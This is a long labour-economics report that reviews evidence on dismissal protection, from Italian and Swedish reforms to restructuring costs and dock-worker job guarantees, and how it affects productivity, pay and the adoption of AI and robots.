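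Most of the gain went to the firms' owners. Workers' share of the value that firms added fell gradually and was 0.7 percentage points lower after five years. If workers had been receiving 60% of that value, they would have got 60 of every 100 of output per worker, and the owners 40. If output then rose to 101.2 and the workers' share fell to 59.3%, workers would still get 60.0 and the owners 41.2. Pay per worker would be no lower than without the reform, but the owners would have kept the whole gain. *Deregulating Job Protection*, a version of the study, lists one of its two authors as working at the research centre of Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation, so a bias towards finding that workers gained nothing seems unlikely.

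Ardito, Berton and colleagues (2021), in *Employment Protection, Workforce Mix and Firm Performance*, studied the same reform and found the opposite result for productivity. They followed about 16,500 firms in Piedmont, in north-west Italy, up to 2017 and compared those with 17 to 30 employees to those with 9 to 13. In 2016 and 2017, the larger firms added about one more worker a year than the smaller ones. Most of the additional workers had little education and did physical work. Output per worker fell relative to the smaller firms, but profits did not.

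Output per worker can fall when a firm hires someone less productive than its current staff, even though total output rises. If 20 people each produce 50,000 euros and a new colleague adds 30,000, the average falls by 1.9%. This does not settle the disagreement, because Ciminelli and Franco found that output per worker rose. Piedmont may differ from the rest of Italy, or the gains may have taken longer than two years to appear, which would make sense because the new rules covered only new hires.

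The hiring incentive, which exempted employers from social security contributions on new permanent staff for three years, up to a cap, may also have distorted both results. Boeri and Garibaldi (2019), in *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms*, examined it together with the new dismissal rules. Firms of every size could claim the incentive, so its effect should largely cancel out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. But small firms used it more, so the subtraction removes too much or too little of that effect.

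Caselli, Locatelli and Schiavo (2026), in *Labor Market Imperfections and Reforms*, add evidence on pay. They estimated how much revenue an additional worker brings in and divided it by what the worker costs. A ratio above 1 means the firm pays less than the worker is worth to it. Both Italian reforms raised the ratio in the affected firms, and more for office staff than for manual workers. This is consistent with the fall in the labour share. However, firing costs are part of what a worker costs, so the ratio doesn't measure only employers' power over wages.

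### Hiring, job security and training in Italy

In theory, cheaper dismissal leads to more dismissals and more hiring. *How Reducing Employment Protection Affects Job Creation and Job Destruction* used records of Italian firms from 2005 to 2014 and found signs that they cut more jobs after the 2012 reform, but no sign that they created more. Employers may not have trusted the new rules to last, which would matter because a worker hired in 2012 could be dismissed years later under a different law. Italy did change the law again. A temporary retention mandate for the AI transition would create a similar problem, since employers would have to guess when it would end.

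After 2015, firms hired more people on permanent contracts or moved temporary staff onto them. Researchers disagree about how much of this the subsidy caused. Caselli and colleagues list studies that find the subsidy was the main cause, one that also finds a separate effect of the dismissal rules, and one that finds no significant effect on employment.

Weaker protection did not make the new permanent jobs shorter. In *Firing Costs and Job Loss*, Pigini and Staffolani (2022) found that people hired under the new rules were at least as likely to be still employed about three and a half years later as people hired under the old ones. Firms seem to have shifted their recruitment towards potentially more productive workers, which helped those workers but possibly hurt the applicants they displaced.

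The Italian evidence also goes against the idea that employers train workers because they cannot dismiss them. According to *Employment Protection and Firm-provided Training*, firms just above the 15-employee threshold trained about 1.5 more workers after the 2012 reform made dismissal easier. This may be partly because these firms had avoided the old rules by using temporary staff, who leave before the employer benefits from training them. Turnover fell once permanent contracts became less risky. A retention mandate that covers only permanent staff could therefore lead employers to offer more temporary contracts and less training. Before 2012, however, Italian employers could still dismiss people at a price, so the finding does not rule out that an employer who had to keep a claims handler would retrain her.

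### Finding work after the 2012 reform

Francesconi and Sonedda (2024), in *Does Weaker Employment Protection Lower the Cost of Job Loss?*, found that Italians who lost their jobs did worse after the 2012 reform weakened employment protection. They should have found new jobs faster if weaker protection made employers readier to hire. The study compared about 76,000 people whose jobs ended either in the year after the reform or two years earlier. Twelve months after the job ended, the later group earned 15% less relative to their pay before the loss and were 7 percentage points less likely to be in work. After nearly three years, these gaps had shrunk to about 4% and 1 point. Young people and people in the South lost most. The version published in July 2026 reports the same pattern.

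The 15% gap reflects both lower pay in new jobs and joblessness, because people without work are counted as earning nothing. Pay before the job loss averaged only about 900 euros a month, so the gap is roughly 135 euros a month.

Francesconi and Sonedda attribute the result to a change in what employers inferred about applicants. Before the reform, a firm that wanted to get rid of a weak worker often had to persuade him to resign. Afterwards it could dismiss him, so employers came to expect more weak workers among job seekers and offered all applicants less.

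A simpler explanation, which the study cannot fully rule out, is that the later group was looking for work in a much worse market. Italian unemployment rose from about 8% in 2011 to about 12% in 2013. The data do not record firm size, so Francesconi and Sonedda could not use workers in small firms as a comparison. They argue that the two groups are close enough in time to have faced similar conditions, and they checked that the two had similar rates of job separation. But people dismissed individually lost 13% to 17%, and everyone else lost about 14%, including people whose temporary contracts had run out and who had never had the protection that the reform removed. A recession would also produce that pattern. The study is weak evidence that easier dismissal harms people who lose their jobs, and somewhat better evidence that it does not quickly help them.

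Job insecurity can also affect people who keep their jobs. Caselli and colleagues mention research that links the weaker protection in Italy to lower fertility and less ability to borrow. A bank may lend less to a worker whose employer can dismiss her cheaply, even if she is never dismissed.

### Swedish workers who lose protection on a birthday

*Deadwood Labor?* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2023) estimates how many older workers in Sweden keep their jobs only because dismissing them is too expensive, which none of the reforms above shows. In 2019, Swedish employees lost nearly all dismissal protection when they turned 67. Their notice period dropped from almost five months on average to one, and seniority no longer protected them in redundancies. No pension or benefit rule changed at 67, so a jump in departures at that age is very likely due to dismissal law.

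Let S be what the employer gains from keeping a worker, compared with its best alternative, and f the firing cost. With protection, the employer keeps her as long as S is at least −f. Without protection, it keeps her only if S is at least 0. The workers who leave when protection ends are those with

−f ≤ S < 0

The employer was losing money on these jobs, but less than dismissing the workers would have cost. Economists call such jobs deadwood. The number of departures measures how many there were, but not how much each one cost the employer.

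When Swedish workers turned 67, 8% of their jobs ended. The share of Swedes that age in work fell from 25% to 22.5%, and few of those who left found another employer. When the government raised the age limit to 68 and later to 69, the drop moved to the new age. Workers who had recently been on long sick leave were two and a half times as likely to leave as healthy ones, which suggests that employers chose whom to dismiss. The share of jobs that ended was twice as large at public employers as at private ones.

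The other 92% stayed, but their earnings fell by 8% on average. Their hourly pay did not change. They worked fewer hours, at least in the public sector, the only one with data on hours for workers this old. Employers had apparently been paying for some hours they did not need, even from people they wanted to keep. Together, the departures and shorter hours reduced total earnings at that age by about a fifth.

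Saez and colleagues found no sign that employers paid workers to leave around the age limit. This counts against the argument that firms and workers will bargain around dismissal law, although an employer may prefer to wait rather than pay when the limit is only a few months away.

The 8% could be too high or too low for other groups. Long-serving Swedes in their sixties have unusually strong protection, and their pay may have risen with age while their output did not. A worker of 67 can draw a pension, so some of those who left may have resigned under mild pressure that a claims handler of 40 would have resisted. The data do not separate resignations from dismissals. In *Deadwood labour* (2024), a short summary of the study, Saez, Schoefer and Seim note that protection shifts the cost of social insurance and retirement onto employers. It works like a benefit that employers pay as wages,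 but only to people who already have a job.

### The trade unions' reading

The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) represents unions in OECD policy debates. Its *Employment Protection Works* (May 2026) argues that dismissal law affects how labour markets adjust but not how many people work. Strict rules reduce hiring in uncertain times but also reduce job losses in recessions, and in TUAC's view the two effects largely cancel out. TUAC also argues that there is no robust evidence that countries with weaker protection do better on productivity.

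The claim about employment holds up fairly well for whole economies. In Piedmont, employment in the affected firms rose after the 2015 reform, but the reform came with a subsidy, and some of the new staff may have come from smaller firms. The 2012 reform seems to have destroyed jobs without creating any. American employment rose when protection became stricter, but probably for reasons that had little to do with the law. These estimates point in different directions, as one would expect if the true effect is small.

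*Labor Market Externalities of Pre-retirement Employment Protection* (Chrostek, Karbownik and Myck, 2024) supports TUAC more directly. Using population-wide records from Poland, it found that special protection for workers approaching retirement had no meaningful overall effect on employment or earnings. However, people who had a job gained slightly at the expense of people without one. That transfer matters if AI mostly reduces the hiring of people who are just starting out.

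Protection can also change how many people in a particular group work. A tenth of the Swedes still employed at 67 stopped working when their protection ended. This favours protection if the aim is to keep older people in work, and TUAC cites OECD research that links stricter rules to higher employment among older workers. It is unknown whether employers hired younger people to replace the Swedes who left.

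TUAC's case on productivity is weaker. The studies of Italian firms, Swedish small firms, Indian plants and OECD industries all found gains from looser rules in at least some firms, and the American study found a loss from stricter ones. Each study has flaws, and the Piedmont study's results conflict with theirs, but it goes too far to say there is no evidence. TUAC accepts the OECD's Italian estimate but describes it as 1% a year, which makes the gain sound larger than it was. It rightly stresses that the labour share fell.

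TUAC also cites the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025*, which found that voluntary job moves raise productivity growth but involuntary ones largely offset the gain. A reform that mainly increases dismissals may therefore do less for the economy than its effect on the dismissing firm suggests. The studies of affected firms do not measure what dismissed workers produce afterwards.

### From modest reforms to a ban

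All these reforms made moderate changes to the cost of dismissal or to who paid it. Before 2012, only about 3,000 Italian reinstatement cases a year reached a tribunal, and Italian law remained fairly strict after both reforms. The 1% gain in productivity therefore doesn't show that banning dismissals would reduce productivity by 1%.

In the Swedish model, an employer's gain from keeping a worker depends on its best alternative, and AI can improve that alternative for many jobs at once. Suppose that in a department of 100 people, as in Sweden, the employer would like to end 8 jobs but finds dismissal too expensive. If AI makes it profitable to replace another 40 people, a ban would preserve 48 such jobs instead of 8. An ordinary firing cost would preserve far fewer of the 40. The loss of output under a ban could then be many times what past reforms suggest, unless the employer finds useful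 work for the 40.

AI could also reduce the economic gain from easier dismissal. In past reforms, much of that gain presumably came from workers moving to employers who could use them better, and fewer such employers may exist if AI replaces people in many occupations at the same time. No reform studied here tests this, because in each case most other firms still wanted the kind of worker who had lost a job.

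Tightening dismissal rules may also not have the opposite effects of loosening them. When Sweden's protection ends at 67, the employer can act within a month on a problem that built up over decades. A new dismissal ban would preserve few jobs that employers no longer wanted at first, but more each year as AI improved, and employers who expected this could stop hiring before the ban took effect. The pandemic dismissal bans in Italy and Türkiye are the closest in form, but they were temporary, and employers expected to need most of their staff again when customers returned.

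## Firm and country data: dismissal law and the adoption of AI and robots

The reforms in Italy, Sweden and elsewhere came too early to show how dismissal law affects the use of today's AI. Firms now report in surveys whether they use it, so economists can compare adoption under strict and loose law. Two studies from 2026 find less AI use where the law is stricter. Neither could use a reform, so each has to account for the other differences between countries.

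### AI use under strict and loose law

In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, Canton (2026), an economist at the European Commission, combined a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere with the OECD's score for rules on collective dismissals (large layoffs). He estimated how the chance that a firm uses a technology changes with that score, allowing for differences in productivity, industry, size, exports and access to skilled staff. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the 12,096 firms with complete data.

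| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal score one unit higher | −9.5 | −1.9 (not significant) | −9.9 |
| Firm is a start-up | +17.1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
| Firm is growing fast | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

The article does not define one unit of the strictness score. If Canton used the OECD's 0-to-6 scale unchanged, each extra point of strictness goes with a drop of 9.5 percentage points in the share of firms using AI, which is very large given that only about 13% of Dutch firms in the survey use it. If he rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, as economists sometimes do, the 9.5 percentage points would be the difference between the loosest possible law and the strictest, and one OECD point would go with a drop of only 1.6 percentage points.

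Canton argues that dismissal law holds back only the technologies that force a firm to reorganise. A firm can rent computing power without changing anyone's job, whereas adopting AI shifts tasks between people and may lead to retraining or layoffs. The weak result for cloud computing fits this argument, and he reports a similarly weak link between dismissal law and the adoption of networked devices.

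Reorganisation doesn't explain the result for digital security well. Better protection against hackers rarely makes anyone redundant, yet its link with dismissal law is as strong as AI's. Digital security may change working procedures more than cloud computing does. But firms in countries with strict dismissal law may also be less digital for unrelated reasons, such as poor management or a lack of finance, and the AI estimate would then partly reflect those reasons too. Reorganisation could explain 7.6 of the 9.5 points if cloud computing is a fair measure of this general lag, but none of them if digital security is the better measure.

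The results by firm size support Canton's argument more strongly. Rules on collective dismissals mainly affect firms big enough to lay off dozens of people at once. He finds that AI use rises faster with firm size in countries with looser rules, while AI use among small and medium-sized firms differs much less from country to country. If strict countries were simply less digital, their small firms should lag about as much as their large ones. The longer working paper behind the article, *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), reports the same pattern and adds a model in which even very productive large firms may decide against a new technology when restructuring costs rise with firm size.

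However, every firm in a country has the same dismissal score, so the comparison is between countries, and surveying thousands more firms would not make it much more reliable. Canton also does not control for capital markets or public research, which critics consider the real causes of Europe's lag.

### Industries that hire and fire often

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, avoid part of this problem by comparing industries within countries. They use surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which cover 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Like the industry studies of productivity, they assume that dismissal rules matter most where staff turnover is high. They measure turnover with American rates from 2018, because dismissal law affects European turnover.

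Suppose, with invented figures, that in a country with loose dismissal rules, 20% of firms in a high-turnover industry and 15% in a low-turnover one use AI extensively. In a country with strict rules, the shares are 12% and 11%. The strict country is 4 points behind in the low-turnover industry, which could have many causes, such as differences in schools or banks. It is 8 points behind in the high-turnover industry, and the method attributes only the additional 4 points to dismissal law.

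Cette and colleagues multiplied each country's score on the OECD index by each industry's turnover rate. When this product is one standard deviation higher, the share of firms that use at least three types of AI is 0.54 standard deviations lower, and a broader measure of adoption is 0.49 lower. The estimates for 2025 alone are larger, at 0.70 and 0.60, but less precise. The share of firms that use no AI at all is not significantly related to the product. Dismissal law may therefore affect how extensively firms use AI more than whether they try it. This would make sense if trying AI requires no reorganisation.

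Dismissal law is not three times as important as organisational capital (roughly what firms have invested in good management), even though the latter's coefficient in the same study is only 0.18. Much of the variation in the product comes from general differences between countries and between industries, which the method removes, and the differences that remain are much smaller than one standard deviation. The index used here also covers rules on temporary contracts, so the estimate does not reflect only the cost of dismissing permanent staff.

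The result held when Cette and colleagues dropped each country and each industry in turn, and when they replaced turnover with other measures of exposure to the rules. They accept that they have not ruled out every other explanation. But another explanation would have to show why AI is held back specifically in the high-turnover industries of countries with strict rules, and that is harder to think of than a reason why a whole country lags.

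Eurostat's survey of why firms don't use AI offers little evidence either way on dismissal law, because it asked about eight obstacles and dismissal rules were not among them. A manager who expected an expensive reorganisation could only have ticked "costs too high" or something similar. Among firms that considered AI in 2025 but did not adopt it, about 71% lacked the expertise, 53% were unsure of the legal consequences and 49% worried about data protection, according to Eurostat figures cited in EESC (2026), a note from an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups.

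### Why studies of robots disagree

Records of industrial robots go back to 1993, long before any survey of AI use. The two main studies of robots and dismissal law reach opposite headline results. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, found fewer robots where the law was strict, using data from 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, studied 14 countries between 1993 and 2013 and argues that strict law leads firms to automate.

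The detailed results are closer to each other than the headline findings are. Presidente's estimate for dismissal law on its own is not statistically significant. But he finds that when a country tightened its law, the number of robots per employee rose more in industries with volatile output than in stable ones. For example, Finland made dismissal harder in 2001, and its volatile industries then added robots faster than those in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which had no such reform. His explanation is that a firm can switch off a robot in a slump but must keep paying a worker it cannot dismiss.

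Traverso and colleagues also found that strict law was associated with relatively more robots in industries that rely on expensive equipment. Workers there can bargain hard because a stoppage leaves costly machines idle, and job security strengthens their position further. Robots make employers less dependent on these workers. In both studies, strict law shifts robots towards certain industries, but the studies differ on the average effect.

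Several differences between the studies could explain that disagreement. Presidente used changes in the law over time, whereas Traverso and colleagues describe their results as correlations. The later period also includes the euro crisis, which hit investment hardest in southern Europe, where laying people off is expensive. Robots may have been scarce under strict law partly because firms there were buying little equipment of any kind.

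The results of Traverso and colleagues hold only for rules that limit an employer's substantive right to dismiss workers, not for procedural requirements. If this carries over to AI, a duty to redeploy workers would affect adoption more than an extra form or a longer notice to the authorities.

It is unclear how much of the robot evidence applies to AI. Bartelsman and colleagues linked strict dismissal law to Europe's slow adoption of information technology since the mid-1990s. Presidente points out that this does not contradict his own result, because official statistics class robots as machinery rather than information technology. A robot usually takes over a defined task such as welding, whereas software often requires a firm to reorganise before anyone knows whether the investment will be profitable. Workers' skills also matter. *Human capital, employment protection and growth in Europe*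 found that industries with well-educated staff have a larger growth advantage over other industries in countries with loose dismissal law, especially near the technological frontier and since the 1990s.

AI resembles information technology in both respects, since much of it does the work of educated office staff and its returns are often uncertain. Given this resemblance, the negative findings of Canton and of Cette and colleagues are unsurprising. But AI could produce Presidente's effect more strongly than robots do, because a firm has to buy a robot but can cancel an AI subscription in a slump.

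Manera and Uccioli studied the kind of innovation, rather than the amount, in European countries that loosened their rules on fixed-term contracts between 2000 and 2016. Innovation shifted from new processes that cut costs towards new products. This fits Presidente's argument, because a firm has less reason to replace workers it can let go when it needs to. It is also compatible with Traverso and colleagues, since under strict law a firm can adopt less technology in total but use a larger share of it to save labour. Strict law could similarly affect AI, with fewer firms using it but a larger share of those firms using it to replace staff. But the reforms concerned temporary workers, and making permanent staff easier to dismiss might not change firms' choices in the same way.

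### What large layoffs cost

Dismissal scores measure legal rules but not what layoffs cost companies. Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, tried to measure this cost using the accounts of listed companies that had announced more than 100 layoffs. They divided the reported cost of each plan by the number of jobs cut, and then by the company's average salary. For instance, the chipmaker Infineon announced 500 layoffs in Germany in 2024 and reported costs of 140 million euros, or 280,000 euros per job. Its average salary was 67,000 euros, so each layoff cost about 50 months' pay.

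They started with about 250 plans and dropped those whose costs they could not assign to one country or separate from other items, such as factory closures. The table shows averages for the remaining plans, weighted by the number of layoffs. The last column shows research spending by each country's technology and biotech companies.

| Country | Plans used | Cost per job, in months of pay | Tech and biotech research, % of GDP |
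|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 | 63 | 0.1 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 0.1 |
| France | 15 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 0.6 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | not stated |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 1.2 |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Switzerland | a handful | 2.5 | 1.8 |

These are the restructuring costs used in the worked example, where an employer replaces a worker if dismissing her costs 7 months' pay and keeps her if it costs 31. They are the amounts companies actually paid, which can be far more than the notice and severance required by law. In 2021 the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica spent more than nine years' salary per person on one plan, but that money was for long-serving staff aged 55 and over to retire early.

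Dismissal law still affects such deals, because a company will pay more for a voluntary exit if a forced one would be slow and risky. Unions, pension schemes and the age of the workforce also affect them. In the United States, Verizon paid 15 months' pay per job and Dropbox paid 3, although the two companies are about equally free to dismiss staff.

The lowest figures in the table are the least reliable. Several Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, cut jobs without reporting any restructuring cost, and Coatanlem and Coste counted those plans as free. Two Danish plans with solid data cost 2.5 and 6.7 months. The Swiss average comes mostly from worldwide plans in which only some of the layoffs were in Switzerland. At the high end, their Italian figure of 52 months is about double the 24 to 30 months they know from their own business experience. Even at 24 months, Italy would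 be more than three times as expensive as the United States, so the broad ranking probably holds.

Countries differ as much in how long layoffs take as in how much they cost. In about 170 large German plans from the past ten years, companies expected to take an average of 4.3 years to finish cutting jobs, compared with 2.2 years for French companies. Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 and had completed them by the end of March. Some European countries also restrict hiring for similar jobs after a layoff, for a year in France and 26 weeks in the Netherlands. A firm that wants to replace one kind of engineer with another may have to wait, or risk a lawsuit over whether the two jobs are similar.

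The technology layoffs of early 2023 show how fast American companies can lay people off, but they don't show that AI was the reason. Coatanlem and Coste present them as a rapid response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. That is doubtful, because Meta had announced its first 11,000 job cuts three weeks earlier.

### Research spending and the Danish reforms

The research column in the table falls as layoffs become more expensive. Coatanlem and Coste report that a curve based on restructuring costs accounts for 93% of the differences between countries (R² = 0.93). They estimate that cutting these costs to about 3 months across the EU could add 300 billion euros a year to research, if high restructuring costs cause the lower research.

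With only about ten countries, a strong correlation may be due to chance or a few special cases. Germany and the United Kingdom spend the same share of GDP on research, although restructuring costs 31 months in Germany and 18 in the United Kingdom. Research is also counted by the company's nationality, so work that the Swiss drug makers Roche and Novartis do in America counts as Swiss. Denmark leads the table largely because it is a small country with a very large drug maker, whose success in obesity treatments has little to do with AI.

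Coatanlem and Coste use a calculation to argue that layoff costs cause the difference. A company starts five software projects at 20 million each, and a success is worth 400 million. Closing a failed project costs 19 million in the United States and 85 million in Germany. If four of the five fail, the American company gains 224 million and the German one loses 40 million.

A failure rate slightly lower than the one assumed would turn the German loss into a profit. With these figures, a German company breaks even when 78% of its projects fail, so it would make money at 75%. The calculation also assumes that a failed project has as many employees as a business with 100 million in annual revenue. Most projects presumably fail before they hire that many people, so closing them would cost much less in either country.

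Their second argument compares Denmark before and after its flexicurity reforms, which began in 1994. Private research spending rose by 125% over about eight years, compared with 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany. But it rose as much in Finland, which made dismissal harder in 2001. Danish unemployment also fell from about 12.5% in 1993 to 5.7% in 1999, and companies tend to spend more on research in a recovery.

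A bigger problem is that the Danish reforms of 1994 and 1998 mainly changed how the state supported unemployed people and got them back to work, and did not cut firing costs by much. If the reforms did raise research spending, that would be evidence for generous, active support of the unemployed, but little evidence about the effect of easier dismissal on its own.

Coatanlem and Coste also cite Australia, which tightened dismissal law in 2009 and whose research spending fell from 2.24% of GDP in 2008 to under 1.7% in 2022. Other changes over those fourteen years, including the end of a mining boom, may have contributed to the fall, and they offer no comparison country.

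### The dispute over Europe's lag in AI

These estimates have had considerable political influence. On Coatanlem and Coste's recommendation, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness adopted the argument about restructuring costs. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organisation, cited their research at a business summit in November 2025, according to Science|Business. They thank him in their paper as a donor to the organisations that funded it. The OECD has since called strict dismissal law "a potential key reason" why continental Europe trails the United States in high technology, in its *Economic Outlook*.

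TUAC disputes this. It attributes the American lead in AI investment to deep capital markets, risk-tolerant venture capital, close links between universities and industry, and public research funding. It says that publicly funded programmes, including military ones, produced much of the technology behind today's AI, and that European start-ups struggle to grow because they cannot raise enough money. TUAC adds that countries with very different dismissal laws often have similarly low AI investment, so loose dismissal law alone is not enough to raise it.

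Coatanlem and Coste's own table supports that last point, since British companies spend no more on research than German ones despite much cheaper layoffs. Against TUAC's wider argument, they say that Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland have much the same access to capital as Germany and still spend at least twice as much of their GDP on technology and biotech research. But drug research makes up a large part of that spending in Denmark and Switzerland, so the reply is weaker than it would be if the research were mostly in AI or software.

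TUAC's explanation fits the development of AI better than its adoption. An insurer in Milan doesn't need venture capital or a nearby research university to buy a claims-handling system that an American company already sells. Weak capital markets also don't readily explain what Cette and colleagues found, in a study that came out after TUAC published its brief in May 2026. A shortage of finance affects a whole country, and there is no obvious reason it would hold back high-turnover industries most. Dismissal law is therefore a plausible cause of slow adoption, but a less convincing explanation for why so few leading AI companies are European.

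Coatanlem and Coste would relax dismissal law only for high earners, which would make it cheaper to close a failed software project and dismiss its engineers. This reform would do little to speed up adoption at an insurer whose claims handlers earn ordinary wages, and neither would more venture capital. Canton favours flexicurity on the Danish model. Denmark has the highest share of firms using AI in the EU, at 42% in 2025 according to the EESC, but that figure alone cannot separate the effect of flexicurity from that of Denmark's other advantages.

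### A rough cost of slower adoption

A country's loss from adopting AI more slowly depends on how much AI raises productivity. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, January 2026) estimates this effect using data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. The paper predicts each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which do not depend on how well the European firm is doing. Simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the gain, because well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI. AI raised output per worker by 4%. The gain came from firms investing more capital per worker, not from job cuts.

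Combining this with Canton's estimate gives a rough cost of strict law. If one more point on the OECD scale lowers the share of firms using AI by 9.5 percentage points, and each of those firms would have gained 4%, then

0.095 × 4% = 0.38%

or about 0.4% of labour productivity per index point. For a worker who produces 50,000 euros a year, the loss is 190 euros. If Canton's score runs from 0 to 1, the loss per OECD point is only about 0.06%, or 32 euros.

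The calculation assumes that the law causes Canton's correlation, which the digital security result gives reason to doubt. It also counts every firm equally. Large firms produce more and show the widest gap between countries with strict and loose dismissal laws, so the calculation could understate the loss in output. But some of the 4% has to pay for the extra capital, so the net gain is smaller than the rise in output per worker.

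The 4% estimate may also be too low for the firms that firing costs deter. Aldasoro and colleagues measured gains that did not come from cutting jobs, whereas most of these firms would need to cut jobs to benefit, and their gains could be much larger. In the worked example from the theory of firing costs, the employer saves 30,000 a year on a salary of 50,000. The estimate is also a short-run average for AI that firms were using before 2026. If better systems raised the gain to 20%, the same gap in adoption would lower labour productivity by 1.9%.

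How long the loss lasts is just as uncertain. In Cette and colleagues' data, the share of firms using at least three types of AI rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025, or 3 percentage points a year. At that pace, a 9.5-point gap is a delay of roughly three years, although the two surveys define AI use differently. If countries with strict dismissal laws follow the same path three years later, the loss disappears once nearly all firms everywhere use AI. It would last longer if early users win customers and skills that latecomers cannot get back, or if large firms in strict countries keep putting off the reorganisation that makes AI profitable.

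## Case histories: industries that guaranteed jobs while they automated

Several industries guaranteed jobs or incomes decades ago while machines took over the work. Most of those guarantees have since ended, so these cases can show how workers fare under a guarantee and what happens when it ends. Surveys of AI use go back only a few years, which is too short to show either. The docks are the most useful case because the shipping container reached ports with very different rules at about the same time.

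Before containers, gangs of men took several days to carry sacks, crates and barrels out of a ship's hold. A few people and a crane can now unload a much larger container ship in hours. An American company first shipped containers in 1956, but they spread through international trade only after 1966.

### The US West Coast: selling the work rules

The West Coast dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up rules that made work for its members. When some cargo arrived on a pallet, dockers had to take it off, set it on the dock and put it back on. Other rules limited the weight of each load and set the size of each gang. In the late 1950s the union decided to give up these rules while employers would still pay it to do so.

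The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change their methods and use labour-saving devices, and freed them from any rule requiring them to hire "unnecessary men". In return, employers would pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already contributed. The annual payment was about 5% of what they spent on dock labour in 1960.

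*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that about $3 million a year went towards early retirement, lump sums and death benefits. The other $2 million backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The guarantee covered all "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so it excluded anyone who joined later.

This part of the deal guaranteed pay, with large exceptions, though the deal is often remembered as a no-layoff promise. The fund would pay a man only if new methods, rather than a fall in trade, had reduced his hours. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. At 1960 labour costs, $2 million would have bought about 2% of the hours worked that year.

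The guarantee was never needed because trade boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War, and hours worked rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. By then the guarantee fund had a surplus of $13 million, and eligible men received about $1,200 each. Keesling cites an estimate that employers gained a net $120 million, about four times what they had paid in.

Most of the early gain came from dropping the rules, before many machines arrived. The union complained that employers were increasing men's workloads instead of mechanising. According to Air Freight News, its president, Harry Bridges, demanded forklifts and faster mechanisation in 1963, and the employers resisted. Without the rules that had limited heavy manual work, union members had good reason to want the machines.

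In 1966 the union traded the pay guarantee for better retirement terms. A man aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could collect $13,000 on retiring, but he lost some of it for each month he stayed on. The timing was unlucky because containers were about to arrive. Between 1966 and 1977, hours worked fell by 55%, even though the ports handled about 80% more cargo.

The union restored the guarantee after a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972, this time at 36 hours a week. A charge of $1 a ton on some containers helped pay for it. The employers capped their liability again in 1973, at $6 million a year. According to Keesling's figures, output per hour reached 5.6 times its 1960 level by 1977, while labour cost per hour rose to 3.8 times. US consumer prices roughly doubled over that period, so the men who remained did very well.

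A version of the guarantee still exists. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) describes a minimum weekly income for eligible registered workers, including those who lose work to technology. The union has accepted automated terminals since 2008 in return for benefits, and its members have the right to maintain and repair the new equipment.

### New York: a guaranteed annual income

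East Coast dockers belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). From 1966, its members in New York had a guaranteed annual income, initially set at 1,400 hours' pay (Bridgman, 2021, *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*). The plan topped up wages and government benefits, such as unemployment benefit, to the guaranteed minimum, as Judge Mahoney explained in a 1986 appeals court ruling. Taxpayers therefore paid part of each idle docker's income.

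Containers spread despite the guarantee. Their share of New York's general cargo (goods other than bulk cargo such as oil and grain) rose from 14% in 1967 to 31% in 1970. On the Pacific Coast, it rose from 17% in 1969 to 37% in 1973. Bridgman's figures also show how much of the productivity gain reached the ports' customers.

| Change from 1966 to 1975 | New York | Pacific Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Tons handled per hour worked | +136% | +184% |
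| Wages per ton, after inflation | −45% | −48% |
| Wages and benefits per ton, after inflation | −14% | −37% |
| Fall in cost per ton if customers had received the whole gain | −58% | −65% |

In New York, wages per ton fell by nearly half, but higher benefits offset most of the saving. Bridgman argues that dockers could keep so much because their employers faced little competition. One union represented dockers at all the ports on each coast, so a shipping line could not avoid it by using another port nearby. Freight costs on US imports barely changed between 1967 and 1973, as containers were spreading.

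Importers and their customers therefore paid for much of the guarantee through prices that did not fall. The guarantee delayed their gain by about a decade. Labour costs fell faster from the late 1970s, as dockers who had worked through the change began to retire and new recruits did not qualify for the compensation schemes. Newcomers also had far fewer jobs to apply for. Capital & Main reports that the port had 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s and later 3,500.

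Comparing the two coasts cannot cleanly separate the effects of their guarantees from other differences between them. New York's benefit costs rose more, which is consistent with its having a guarantee throughout the container's first years while the West Coast had none from 1966 to 1972. But the ports also handled different cargo, and West Coast productivity grew faster for reasons that may have been unrelated to either plan.

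### Britain: a ban on compulsory redundancy

British dockers had the strongest protection of the three. The National Dock Labour Scheme began in 1947 as a remedy for casual work, in which men turned up each morning without knowing whether anyone would hire them. A docker on the register received attendance money and a guaranteed minimum wage, and from 1967 he also had permanent employment. Ports in the scheme could use only registered men for dock work.

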